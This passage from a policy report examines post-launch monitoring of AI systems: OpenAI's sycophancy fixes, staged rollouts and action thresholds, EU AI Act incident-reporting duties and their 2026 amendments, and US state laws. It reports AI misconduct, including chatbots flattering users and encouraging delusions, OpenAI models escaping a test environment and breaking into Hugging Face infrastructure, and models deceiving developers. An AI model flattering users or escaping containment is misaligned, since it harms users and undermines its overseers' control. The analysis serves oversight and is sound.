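All three results suggest an improvement, which is encouraging, but the automated one probably exaggerates it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built this test around cases where its existing models did badly. The August model was therefore bound to score low, and a new model with different weaknesses would tend to do better even if it were no safer overall. A fairer test would use new cases that weren't chosen because one model had failed them. The test also didn't exist when the August model launched, so the company could only apply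 it to that model afterwards.

A fix can cause problems elsewhere, so it helps to repeat the older tests too. Most of OpenAI's other safety scores rose between August and October, but the share of wrong answers on a test of factual questions went up from 49% to 52%.

More importantly, these checks measured ChatGPT's replies, not their effect on people's lives. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, which would be 750,000 people out of 500 million. It gave this figure for only one period and warned that estimates of such rare behaviour could change substantially as its methods improved. To find out whether the safeguards made people less dependent, OpenAI would have to measure attachment in the same way for months, preferably comparing users with a randomly chosen group who got the safeguards later. Delaying a mental health safeguard for some users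 is hard to justify, so the company might instead have to compare places or languages where the safeguards arrived at different times.

OpenAI's standard pre-release tests for new models now cover emotional reliance, a problem that appeared while earlier models were in use.

### Choosing a response

Rollback and retraining are only two of the possible responses:

| Response | Example | When it works best | Main weakness |
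|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | OpenAI restores the earlier GPT-4o | A recent update caused the problem | Does not undo what people have already done |
| Restriction | A chatbot stops giving advice on doses | The harm is confined to one use or group | Also blocks people who would have benefited |
| Redesign | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT to encourage human contact | The product is useful apart from the problem | Takes months and may create new faults |
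| Warning | ChatGPT suggests a break in a long session | Users can protect themselves once they know | Many people ignore it |
| Compensation | A bank reopens loan applications its software wrongly rejected | The victims are identifiable | Rarely possible for a diffuse impact |
| Withdrawal | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | No milder response is enough | Hurts people who rely on the system |

Cheng and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that warnings, which are popular because they are cheap, reduce the effect of flattery. People who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but the flattery affected them just as much. Making the reply less warm did not reduce the effect either. A more specific warning, such as "this chatbot tends to take your side", might work better, but the experiments did not test one.

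A provider can also combine responses over time. It could restrict a feature the day it receives a serious signal, test the cause while the restriction is in place, and then redesign the feature or lift the restriction. The restriction makes a longer test much less risky.

### The cost of delay and the case for thresholds

Suppose that an update makes a health chatbot too ready to agree that side effects are a good reason to stop a prescription. Patients recommend the chatbot to each other, and the number who have stopped a medicine because of it doubles every four weeks. If 1,000 people are affected when the first signal appears, the number after t weeks is

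N(t) = 1,000 × 2^(t/4)

Two companies might handle this as follows:

| | Faster company | Slower company |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Test of cause | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Decision | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| Action and re-measurement | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Total | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
| People affected by the end | 8,000 | 64,000 |

The slower company takes twice as long and ends with eight times as many people affected. It spends eight of its twelve extra weeks on triage and the decision, where waiting adds no evidence. If either company had stopped the chatbot from discussing prescriptions after four weeks and kept testing, the number of people affected would have stayed at 2,000.

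Delay matters less if harm grows steadily. With 1,000 new cases every four weeks, the totals would be 4,000 and 7,000. Doubling also cannot last, because the chatbot eventually runs out of new users. But at the start of a problem, nobody knows whether cases will grow steadily or double.

One way to save time is to agree on thresholds before launch, so that a certain result leads to a certain action without another round of meetings. Dai, Raji and colleagues make this part of their proposal for collecting reports. In their example for ChatGPT, dangerous behaviour on a wide scale would lead to a rollback and an inquiry into why internal tests had missed it. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, suggests numerical limits. Software that decides which patients need urgent care could have a limit on how much its rate of missed serious cases differs between groups:

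|FNR₁ − FNR₂| ≤ ε

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of serious cases that the software misses in each group, and ε is the largest difference allowed between groups. If ε is 3 percentage points and the software misses 5% of serious cases among men and 9% among women, the difference of 4 points triggers a review or a rollback.

Publishing the threshold for action in advance also makes it much harder for managers to delay. Once a product is earning money, they can always find a reason to wait for better data. Choosing ε is still a value judgement, and the people affected should have a say in it.

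A numerical threshold would not have stopped the April update, because OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy. For problems that nobody has defined, a company can instead decide in advance how many objections or reports will trigger a response. It might delay any launch by a week if two expert testers object, even if they can't explain why, or start an investigation when 50 users independently report something similar. Such rules will cause some false alarms, so the first response should be easy to carry out and reverse. A company could investigate at one threshold, restrict the feature at a higher one and roll back the update at the highest.

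### The public as test subjects

A serious objection to all of this is that it treats the public as test subjects. The companies compare poorly with academic researchers on this point. Cheng and colleagues obtained approval for their live experiment from Stanford University's ethics board and informed consent from 800 people, limited the experiment to minor conflicts, and told participants afterwards what they had done. OpenAI released a more sycophantic version of its chatbot, which had 500 million weekly users, and did not announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle.

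For someone who stopped taking a medicine, it makes little difference that OpenAI was trying to improve its product and not to study flattery, or that every industry learns from its customers.

The objection is strongest when harm is irreversible. A rollback can't help someone who has died, and compensation helps only the family. Some less dramatic losses are also permanent, such as a friendship that ends because a chatbot called the friend toxic, or a school year in which a pupil learned little. In the example, 8,000 people stopped a medicine even though the faster company did well by most standards. This is a particularly harsh form of Collingridge's dilemma, because the evidence that would justify control is the harm itself.

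Continuous evaluation should not be the only protection. If a harm is foreseeable and irreversible, developers should rule it out as far as they can before launch, and not release the system if they fail. OpenAI already tests for some such harms, including help with biological weapons, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy too. These safeguards only work if companies keep to them under competitive pressure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the April update.

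A gradual release limits how many people suffer harms that nobody foresaw. Suppose that an update would seriously harm 1 in 1,000 users. Releasing it to all 500 million users at once would harm about 500,000 people, whereas 10,000 volunteers trying it first would limit the number harmed to about 10 and give the provider a good chance of noticing before more people get it. Using volunteers, as OpenAI now plans to do for some updates, also partly addresses the complaint about consent. But volunteers cannot consent on behalf of their relatives, and they are probably more confident with technology than the people most at risk.

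The first stage would miss rarer harms, just as tests before launch do. If the update harms 1 in 100,000 users, it will probably harm none of the 10,000 volunteers. A second stage of 5 million people would include about 50 victims, which may be enough to detect the problem and is far fewer than the 5,000 in a full release. But a slow release also has victims when an update makes a system safer, because everyone still waiting has the less safe version. So it makes sense to release a fix for a known danger faster than a new personality.

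Gradual release is least helpful against irreversible harms that build up slowly. If dependence on a chatbot takes a year to develop, a two-week trial with volunteers will not reveal it, and few companies would hold back an update for a year to find out. But they could keep a random group of users on the old version for that long. Until the results are in, they could also limit the features most likely to encourage dependence, especially for children.

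## Legal duties to monitor and report after launch

Most of the safeguards OpenAI adopted after the April 2025 update were voluntary, so it could drop them. A legal duty is harder to drop and can give people outside the company information. The most detailed duties are in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit or sorting emergency calls. Annex I lists safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI that performs a safety function in one of these products is often high-risk too. A general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT normally belongs to neither group, although separate duties cover the model behind it.

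### How information should reach the regulator

Suppose that a supermarket chain buys software to rank job applicants. The company that sells the software is the provider, and the supermarket is the deployer. Four articles of the Act are meant to carry information from the people who use or encounter the software to someone who can act on it:

- Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the software performs for as long as it is in use. The aim is to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. A written plan sets out how the provider will do this.
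- Under Article 26, the supermarket must monitor the software according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If it has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale.
- Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to that authority. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission.
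- Under Article 85, anyone who thinks that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the authority, including an applicant whom the software ranked last.

This sensible design works best for problems the provider has already thought of. The supermarket follows instructions that the provider wrote before launch. If these never mention career breaks, the supermarket may not check whether the software rejects people who took time off to raise children. Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to look for new risks in their monitoring data. But it covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through the system's design or better information for deployers.

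Complaints have a similar limit, because Article 85 covers breaches of the Act, not harm in general. A pupil who has stopped attempting maths problems could describe what happened to her but would struggle to name a rule that anyone broke. The authority must take complaints into account when deciding what to investigate, but it does not have to give each complainant a decision.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

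The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original Act required the Commission to lay down a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The amended Article 72 instead requires the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a template that is voluntary according to the explanatory part of the Regulation.

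Providers therefore still need a plan, but they can design their own. That makes some sense, because a lift manufacturer and a recruitment company have little in common. But authorities will find it harder to compare plans or combine the results, and a provider can fill its plan with whatever it already measures.

The dates are more confusing. The amendments postpone only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the requirements for high-risk systems. Articles 72, 73 and 85 are in Chapter IX, so they have applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026:

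| Class of system | Articles 72 and 73 apply from | Definition of high-risk and main requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Not directly; the Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Same |
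| Annex I, Section B products other than machinery, such as cars and aircraft | Not directly; these products have their own laws | No date for the main requirements, which will come through those laws |

For the products in Section A, the amendments made the monitoring and reporting duties apply earlier. The original Act delayed all duties tied to these products until August 2027, whereas the new text delays only those in Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the same interpretation.

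But these two articles probably bind hardly anyone yet. They apply to providers of high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed Article 6, which defines high-risk. Even if that definition can be used before it formally applies, Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the date the Chapter III requirements apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption seems to cover any system now on sale. The main exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

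If the recruitment company first sells its software in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the exemption may allow it to keep selling the same version to private employers without ever having to monitor it under the Act. Most AI software changes often, so many providers will eventually lose the exemption, but they will also have a new reason to describe each update as minor.

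Article 26 is also postponed, so until December 2027 at the earliest, a provider that does monitor its system cannot rely on the Act to make deployers supply the data.

### A death, discrimination and a change of habits

Once these duties fully apply, a great deal will depend on what counts as a serious incident. Under the Act, an AI system's failure or other incident is serious if it causes one of four outcomes, even indirectly:

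- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission was supposed to explain this in guidance by August 2025. It released a draft for consultation that September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Under the draft, three cases would turn out very differently:

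| Case | Would the provider have to report it? | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency software ranks a heart attack as not urgent, and the caller dies | Yes | 10 days |
| Hiring software rejects qualified women at many employers | Yes, if somebody discovers it | 15 days, or 2 if it amounts to a "widespread infringement" |
| A chatbot update leads 200,000 more people to stop discussing important decisions with anyone | No | None |

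The caller's death is the easiest case. The software contributed only indirectly, but indirect causes count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an AI system as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident. It gives a similar example, in which a doctor misses a condition because a system wrongly classified the patient as low-risk. The emergency service would have to tell the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours.

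If the software were a medical device, however, the provider would not report the death under the AI Act. For these devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

How broadly the Commission interprets those rights therefore matters, and its draft is narrow. The Act does not require a breach of fundamental rights to be "serious", although it uses that word for harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment. The Commission nevertheless wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". Its examples include credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods and hiring software that excludes candidates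 by gender or ethnicity, so the hiring software in the table would qualify.

The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This concern is fair, since the US consumer bureau has struggled with millions of complaints. But the draft also describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should reveal "potentially harmful patterns", and patterns often consist of cases that look small. If hiring software wrongly rejects thirty women at each of 200 companies, each company may think it has not seen a large-scale breach, although the total is 6,000 women. The provider could add up the cases, but only if the companies tell it about them.

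Discrimination also fits awkwardly with the draft's description of an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Software that learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men may have done so since its first day, without deviating from anything. The Commission's examples show that it wants such cases reported anyway. But nothing signals that they have begun, and the reporting deadline runs only from when somebody becomes aware of them. If a provider never compares the software's results for men and women, the deadline may never start.

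The chatbot update meets almost none of the conditions for a mandatory report. The chatbot is probably not high-risk, and it has not malfunctioned, since it gives helpful advice as its makers intended. Nobody has died, and the provider has not broken any obvious rule on fundamental rights. The draft counts a psychological illness as serious if it prevents someone from functioning day to day. That could cover a user who develops delusions, but talking to friends less often is far less serious. Even if an AI tutor were high-risk because it graded pupils, its provider would not have to file a report just because pupils had come to depend on it.

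Under the Act, a "widespread infringement" is an act contrary to EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries. The draft's examples of such interests include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, so the term could cover some diffuse impacts, but only those caused by unlawful acts. The Commission adds that a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident, so the term shortens the deadline for some reports without making anything new reportable.

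### Reporting before the cause is known

Most tests of what caused an incident take much longer than the deadlines allow, so a provider that waits for proof will usually report late. In the earlier example of a health chatbot, even the faster company took five weeks to find out whether an update was responsible. The Act therefore requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and lets providers send an incomplete report first.

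After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The draft's examples are software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. This rule could have mattered in April 2025 if ChatGPT had been a high-risk system, because OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on a Sunday night and began a rollback the next day. But the provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so it could send them a short message, keep a copy of the faulty version and fix the problem the same evening.

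### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has applied since August 2025. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases.

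The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. If companies follow this, fewer signals should go unread for lack of someone assigned to read them.

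These duties could cover the man who dismisses his chest pain on a chatbot's advice, since the code includes deaths. The change in people's habits is again harder to fit under them. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health or on society as a whole, so a provider might have to assess whether its model was isolating people. But it would do so in a risk assessment rather than an incident report, and it would largely decide for itself how hard to look.

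In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The Commission had to ask for the number of incidents, which suggests that the reports it already had did not give it a complete picture.

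### Duties in the United States

The US has no general law like the AI Act. In July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed laws of their own, while a federal memorandum covers the government's own use of AI:

| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do |
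|---|---|---|
| Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Federal agencies | Monitor "high-impact" AI for poor performance and adverse effects |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027) | Large developers of such models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |

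The White House budget office's memorandum comes closest of the three to continuous evaluation. It covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it for unforeseen circumstances and changes in context, and offer people a way to appeal. They should also seek feedback from users and the public. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. These duties bind the agency, not the company that sold it the software, so the company learns of a problem only if the agency reports it.

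SB 53 is much narrower. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a "catastrophic risk", generally one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. None of the three cases above would qualify. If a chatbot's advice contributed to one man's death, SB 53 would not require its developer to report it. New York's law largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline.

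Because the law is so narrow, a small state office can read every report about stolen weights, and developers can hardly claim not to know what it covers. But it leaves ordinary harms to regulators and courts, which usually act only after somebody alleges harm. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that October, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI presented it as safe when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has built, especially for younger users.

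Lawsuits can uncover internal documents that no incident report would contain. But they are slow and require a plaintiff who knows of a harm, which again rules out most diffuse impacts.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

Both SB 53 and the EU's code rely partly on documents that companies write themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how it will manage catastrophic risks, and California can fine it up to $1 million for not following that framework. How strict this duty is therefore depends on what the developer commits to in its framework.

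*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks, the part of a framework that matters most for unforeseen impacts.

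These grades measure what companies have written down, and some companies may do more in practice. Anthropic, for example, searches its usage records. But a regulator can hold a company only to what is in its framework. The frameworks also concentrate on catastrophes, so a company with a perfect score might still not be looking for harms such as loneliness or lost skills.

### The incentive not to look

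A company that looks for harm creates evidence against itself. McGregor points out that plaintiffs can demand a company's own records, and regulators can too. A provider that discovers discrimination in its hiring software must report it within 15 days, investigate, and perhaps withdraw the product. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that breaches of the reporting duty can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and that civil claims are also possible. A provider that never checks its software might avoid these duties and penalties for years.

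A simple calculation shows when looking makes financial sense. Let q be the chance that a product is causing a hidden harm, k the cost of investigating, R the cost of repairing the product, and E the extra damages that the company's own findings would bring. If it does not look, outsiders may still discover the harm, with probability d, and the company then pays P. Looking is cheaper if

k + q(R + E) < q × d × P

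or, rearranged,

d > (k/q + R + E) / P

Suppose that q is 20%, k is €1 million, R is €10 million, E is €20 million and P is €60 million. These amounts are invented, but they show how much each reform could help:

| Reform | Chance of discovery above which looking is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Legal protection removes the extra damages (E = 0) | 25% |
| Heavier penalties for harm that outsiders discover (P = €120 million) | 29% |
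| Both | 12.5% |

Either reform would persuade some companies to look, and the two work better together. But outsiders may have almost no chance of discovering a diffuse impact, because often only the provider has enough data. If the chance of discovery were 1%, a company in this example would still save money by not looking, even with both reforms. Changing that would require a duty to measure specific things, or much more access for outsiders.

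Companies have other motives. Many employees want to know whether their product hurts people, and a company that finds a problem early may keep customers it would otherwise lose. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users seemed too attached to ChatGPT, even though the figure could help anyone suing the company. Such openness is valuable, but a law should not depend on it, especially when openness costs a company money and its competitors disclose nothing.

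### Protecting those who report

The mildest remedy is to promise that a report will not count as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models already does this. The promise may reassure company lawyers, but victims could still use the facts in the report, so the extra damages in the calculation would hardly change.

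Aviation goes further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The scheme mostly protects individuals from their regulator, but an AI company would also want protection from lawsuits by people it had harmed. That protection could leave a family unable to prove why a relative died.

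A better compromise would protect the analysis but not the underlying records. Similarly, US law makes certain hospital safety reviews privileged, but not a patient's medical records. For a chatbot, lawyers could still obtain the conversations and the dates of updates, but the company's study of what went wrong could not be used in court. The drawback is that this study might be the only evidence of a diffuse impact that no single conversation reveals. It would be reasonable to withdraw the protection if the company found a serious harm and did nothing about it.

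Employees also need protection, because they may know about a harm their company has decided not to report. SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain staff who disclose a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and requires an anonymous internal channel for reports. EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act. Neither law clearly protects an engineer who reports a concern that a lawful product is making millions of people slightly worse at making their own decisions.

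### Outside access and independent monitors

Outsiders with access to data are more likely to discover a harm, even if the company is unwilling to look for it. The European Union's 2026 amendments gave the AI Office considerable powers to obtain such access. These powers cover systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can enter premises and order a company to keep data, give access to a system and explain it. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. A company that resists may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

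The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. This should make companies somewhat less afraid that what they share will be used as evidence in unrelated cases, but it also limits what other regulators can learn.

An older law, the Digital Services Act, is in some ways better suited to diffuse impacts. Even if no incident has occurred, the largest platforms and search engines must assess risks to users' physical and mental well-being every year, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. A chatbot comes under these rules if it counts as such a service or is built into one. Researchers could then request data to find out whether an update had changed how often people talk to their friends, if they could protect the privacy of the conversations.

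An independent monitor can compare users before and after each update, which a one-off request for data does not allow. It also needs staff who can tell whether a company's numbers are right. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties for general-purpose models rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories are campaigning for stricter enforcement, but their argument also applies to claims about effects on users.

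Paying for audits is a persistent difficulty. An auditor hired by the company has a reason to be lenient, while a regulator with a small budget can examine only a few systems. The AI Office can recover its costs from a company that broke the law, but not from one that turns out to have complied. A levy on the largest providers, in proportion to their number of users, would avoid both the auditor's conflict of interest and the regulator's lack of funds.

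What the monitor is responsible for matters as much as its independence. A monitor that only checks compliance will confirm that the provider has a plan and meets its deadlines, but may never ask whether the plan measures anything important. A more useful monitor could choose one or two comparisons itself before a major update. For example, it could compare how users with and without the update describe their contact with other people three months later. The provider would randomly assign users to the two groups, and the monitor would publish the result whatever it was.

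## Changing the rules when new impacts are found

Suppose an independent monitor makes such a comparison and finds that a chatbot update has led people to see less of their friends. The provider has probably broken no law, so a regulator could do little about it. Lawmakers would have to amend the rules, unless they had already worded them broadly enough to cover the problem. Broad wording and built-in revision are two ways to make rules "future-proof", which usually means that they stay effective as technology and its uses change.

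### Broad wording and lists that somebody updates

The EU's AI Act uses both broad rules and a list that can be updated. Article 5 bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm. It names no particular product, so it could apply to a companion chatbot that manipulates lonely users, even if nobody had such a chatbot in mind. Annex III lists specific high-risk uses, and the European Commission can add to it.

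A broadly worded rule applies to a new product from the day it appears, and a company can't easily escape the rule by redesigning the product. But nobody can be sure what the rule covers until a regulator or a court decides. A small company may drop a harmless feature because it can't afford legal advice, while a richer competitor takes the risk.

Broad wording can also have unexpected gaps. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the Act's lists, considered whether Article 5 already banned AI that makes fake nude pictures of real people. The Commission concluded that the ban on manipulation did not cover these systems, because they do not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

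A list is much clearer than broad wording. A company that sells hiring software can look at Annex III and see that it has to comply. But a list covers only what its drafters thought of, and a company may be able to design a product that falls just outside it. Broad wording therefore seems better for harms that almost everyone would recognise, whatever tool causes them. Lists are better for expensive duties that companies need to plan for, if somebody keeps the lists up to date.

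### Planned adaptation

Governments often promise to update their rules but fail to do so. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that updated their rules properly. A programme qualified if officials had committed in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch, someone made a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review, and someone with the power to amend the rule was willing to do so.

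McCray and colleagues found 32 initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and only five qualified. Over half failed the more basic requirement that the agency carry out the plan and change the substance of at least one rule. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any review had happened. In other cases, agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered it but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

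The survey was preliminary and relied partly on asking around, so there may be more than five. Still, five is very few, given that every president from Carter to Clinton had told agencies to review their old rules.

### Air pollution standards

The most developed of the five programmes sets US limits for common air pollutants. In 1977, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review these limits every five years, starting in 1980. In each review, EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant's health effects and a committee of outside experts checks the summary. Policy staff wait for this check before considering whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency.

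The reviews led the EPA to change both what it measured and how much it allowed when regulating particulate matter, which includes soot and dust. The agency first measured all suspended particles, because people were worried about visible black smoke. Studies then linked illness more closely to small particles. In 1987 the EPA switched to measuring particles less than 10 micrometres across. In 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5 micrometres, which it tightened in 2006. The evaluators of the maths tutor also changed what they measured when they began to count blank answers.

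McCray and colleagues cite estimates that about three-quarters of the benefits of all US regulation came from clean air rules, and that particulate limits accounted for about 90% of those benefits. Particulate limits would then account for about two-thirds of the total (0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68). The estimates are very uncertain, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would have come without scheduled reviews.

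The EPA also missed its five-year deadlines. The three revisions came about ten years apart, and the agency began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. This suggests that a deadline is much more useful if somebody can enforce it.

A review date also encourages people to gather evidence. If everyone thinks a rule is permanent, few people will pay to find out whether it was right. Congress, for example, funded a ten-year research programme to prepare for the particulate reviews.

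Drug regulation was weaker when McCray and colleagues studied it. Companies tested new drugs on fairly small groups of mostly healthy adults, and regulators then relied on busy doctors to report side effects. After a scandal over the painkiller Vioxx, the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2006 that regulators review all the evidence on each new drug five years after its launch. It also proposed that the safety office share authority with the office that had approved the drug.

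All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. In the clearest cases, outsiders such as Congress imposed this separation on the agency. AI regulators could separate the roles too, but they would have less time. A chatbot may change several times before a study of it is finished, whereas soot particles were much the same in 1997 as in 1987.

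### Ways to revise the AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current rules for revising it. The main routes differ in who decides and on what evidence:

| Route | Who decides | How often | Evidence | Must providers' routine monitoring data reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding high-risk uses (Article 7) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | At any time; the Commission checks the need every year | A risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed | No |
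| Changing the exemptions from the high-risk list (Article 6) | The same | At any time | "Concrete and reliable evidence" | No |
| Adding bans, or new areas to the high-risk list (Article 112) | Parliament and the Council, through a new law | The Commission reviews bans yearly, and areas by August 2028 and then every four years | No fixed standard | No, but national authorities must answer the Commission's questions |
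| Guidelines (Article 96) | The Commission | When it sees a need | The state of the art and existing standards | No |
| Technical standards (Article 40) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No fixed cycle | The judgement of the experts who take part | No |
| Sandboxes (Article 57) | National authorities run them but cannot change the Act | Yearly reports | Results of supervised tests | Only from companies that take part |

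The Commission changes the high-risk list through "delegated acts", which let it amend certain details without a full new law. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, has three months to object and can extend this to six. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) confirms that the Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and that the power renews automatically unless either body opposes it.

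Guidelines and standards affect what companies do without changing the Act's text. Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, although courts can disagree. If a provider follows an official standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards are therefore a good place for technical detail that will soon be out of date, but the experts who write them may end up deciding questions of value, such as how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable.

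A sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision. It can reveal that a rule is unclear or unworkable, and authorities must report each year on what they have learned, including any lessons for revising the Act. But a sandbox covers few companies for a limited time, so it is unlikely to reveal a harm that builds up over years.

Reports of serious incidents should reach the Commission through national authorities, but no route requires providers to send the routine data they collect under their monitoring plans. This gap, visible in the last column of the table, is the main weakness because diffuse impacts would mostly appear in that data.

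### The evidence in the first yearly review

For its first review, the European Commission asked national governments for their views, ran a public consultation that drew 547 replies, and examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30%, or roughly 1,100, deserved a closer look. The Commission gave only approximate figures because the monitor's summaries of news stories were often too brief to classify.

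Most of the governments that responded thought it was too early to change anything, since authorities had not begun enforcing the bans and the high-risk duties did not yet apply. The Commission identified one gap, concerning intimate images, and listed other uses of AI to keep watching.

Companion and mental health chatbots were among them. The Commission found that most would not fit any use on the high-risk list, although the ban on manipulation might cover the worst. The Commission can add uses to the list itself, but only within the eight areas already in Annex III, such as employment and education. None of these clearly covers a chatbot that people treat as a friend. If none does, regulating such chatbots as high-risk would take a new law. The Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

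The review also considered AI for people who study on their own. The Commission decided that most such systems were not risky enough to list, partly because it had found no incidents involving them. But growing dependence on an AI tutor produces no incidents, so their absence is very weak evidence that these systems are harmless.

The Act allows the Commission to look more widely. Under Article 7, it must consider how far a use of AI has caused harm or "given rise to significant concerns", as shown, for example, by reports or documented allegations. Patterns in complaints and comparisons of users with and without an update could therefore count as evidence. For the next review, the Commission plans to coordinate monitoring with national authorities. It would learn much more about diffuse impacts if it also asked the largest providers for a few specific comparisons.

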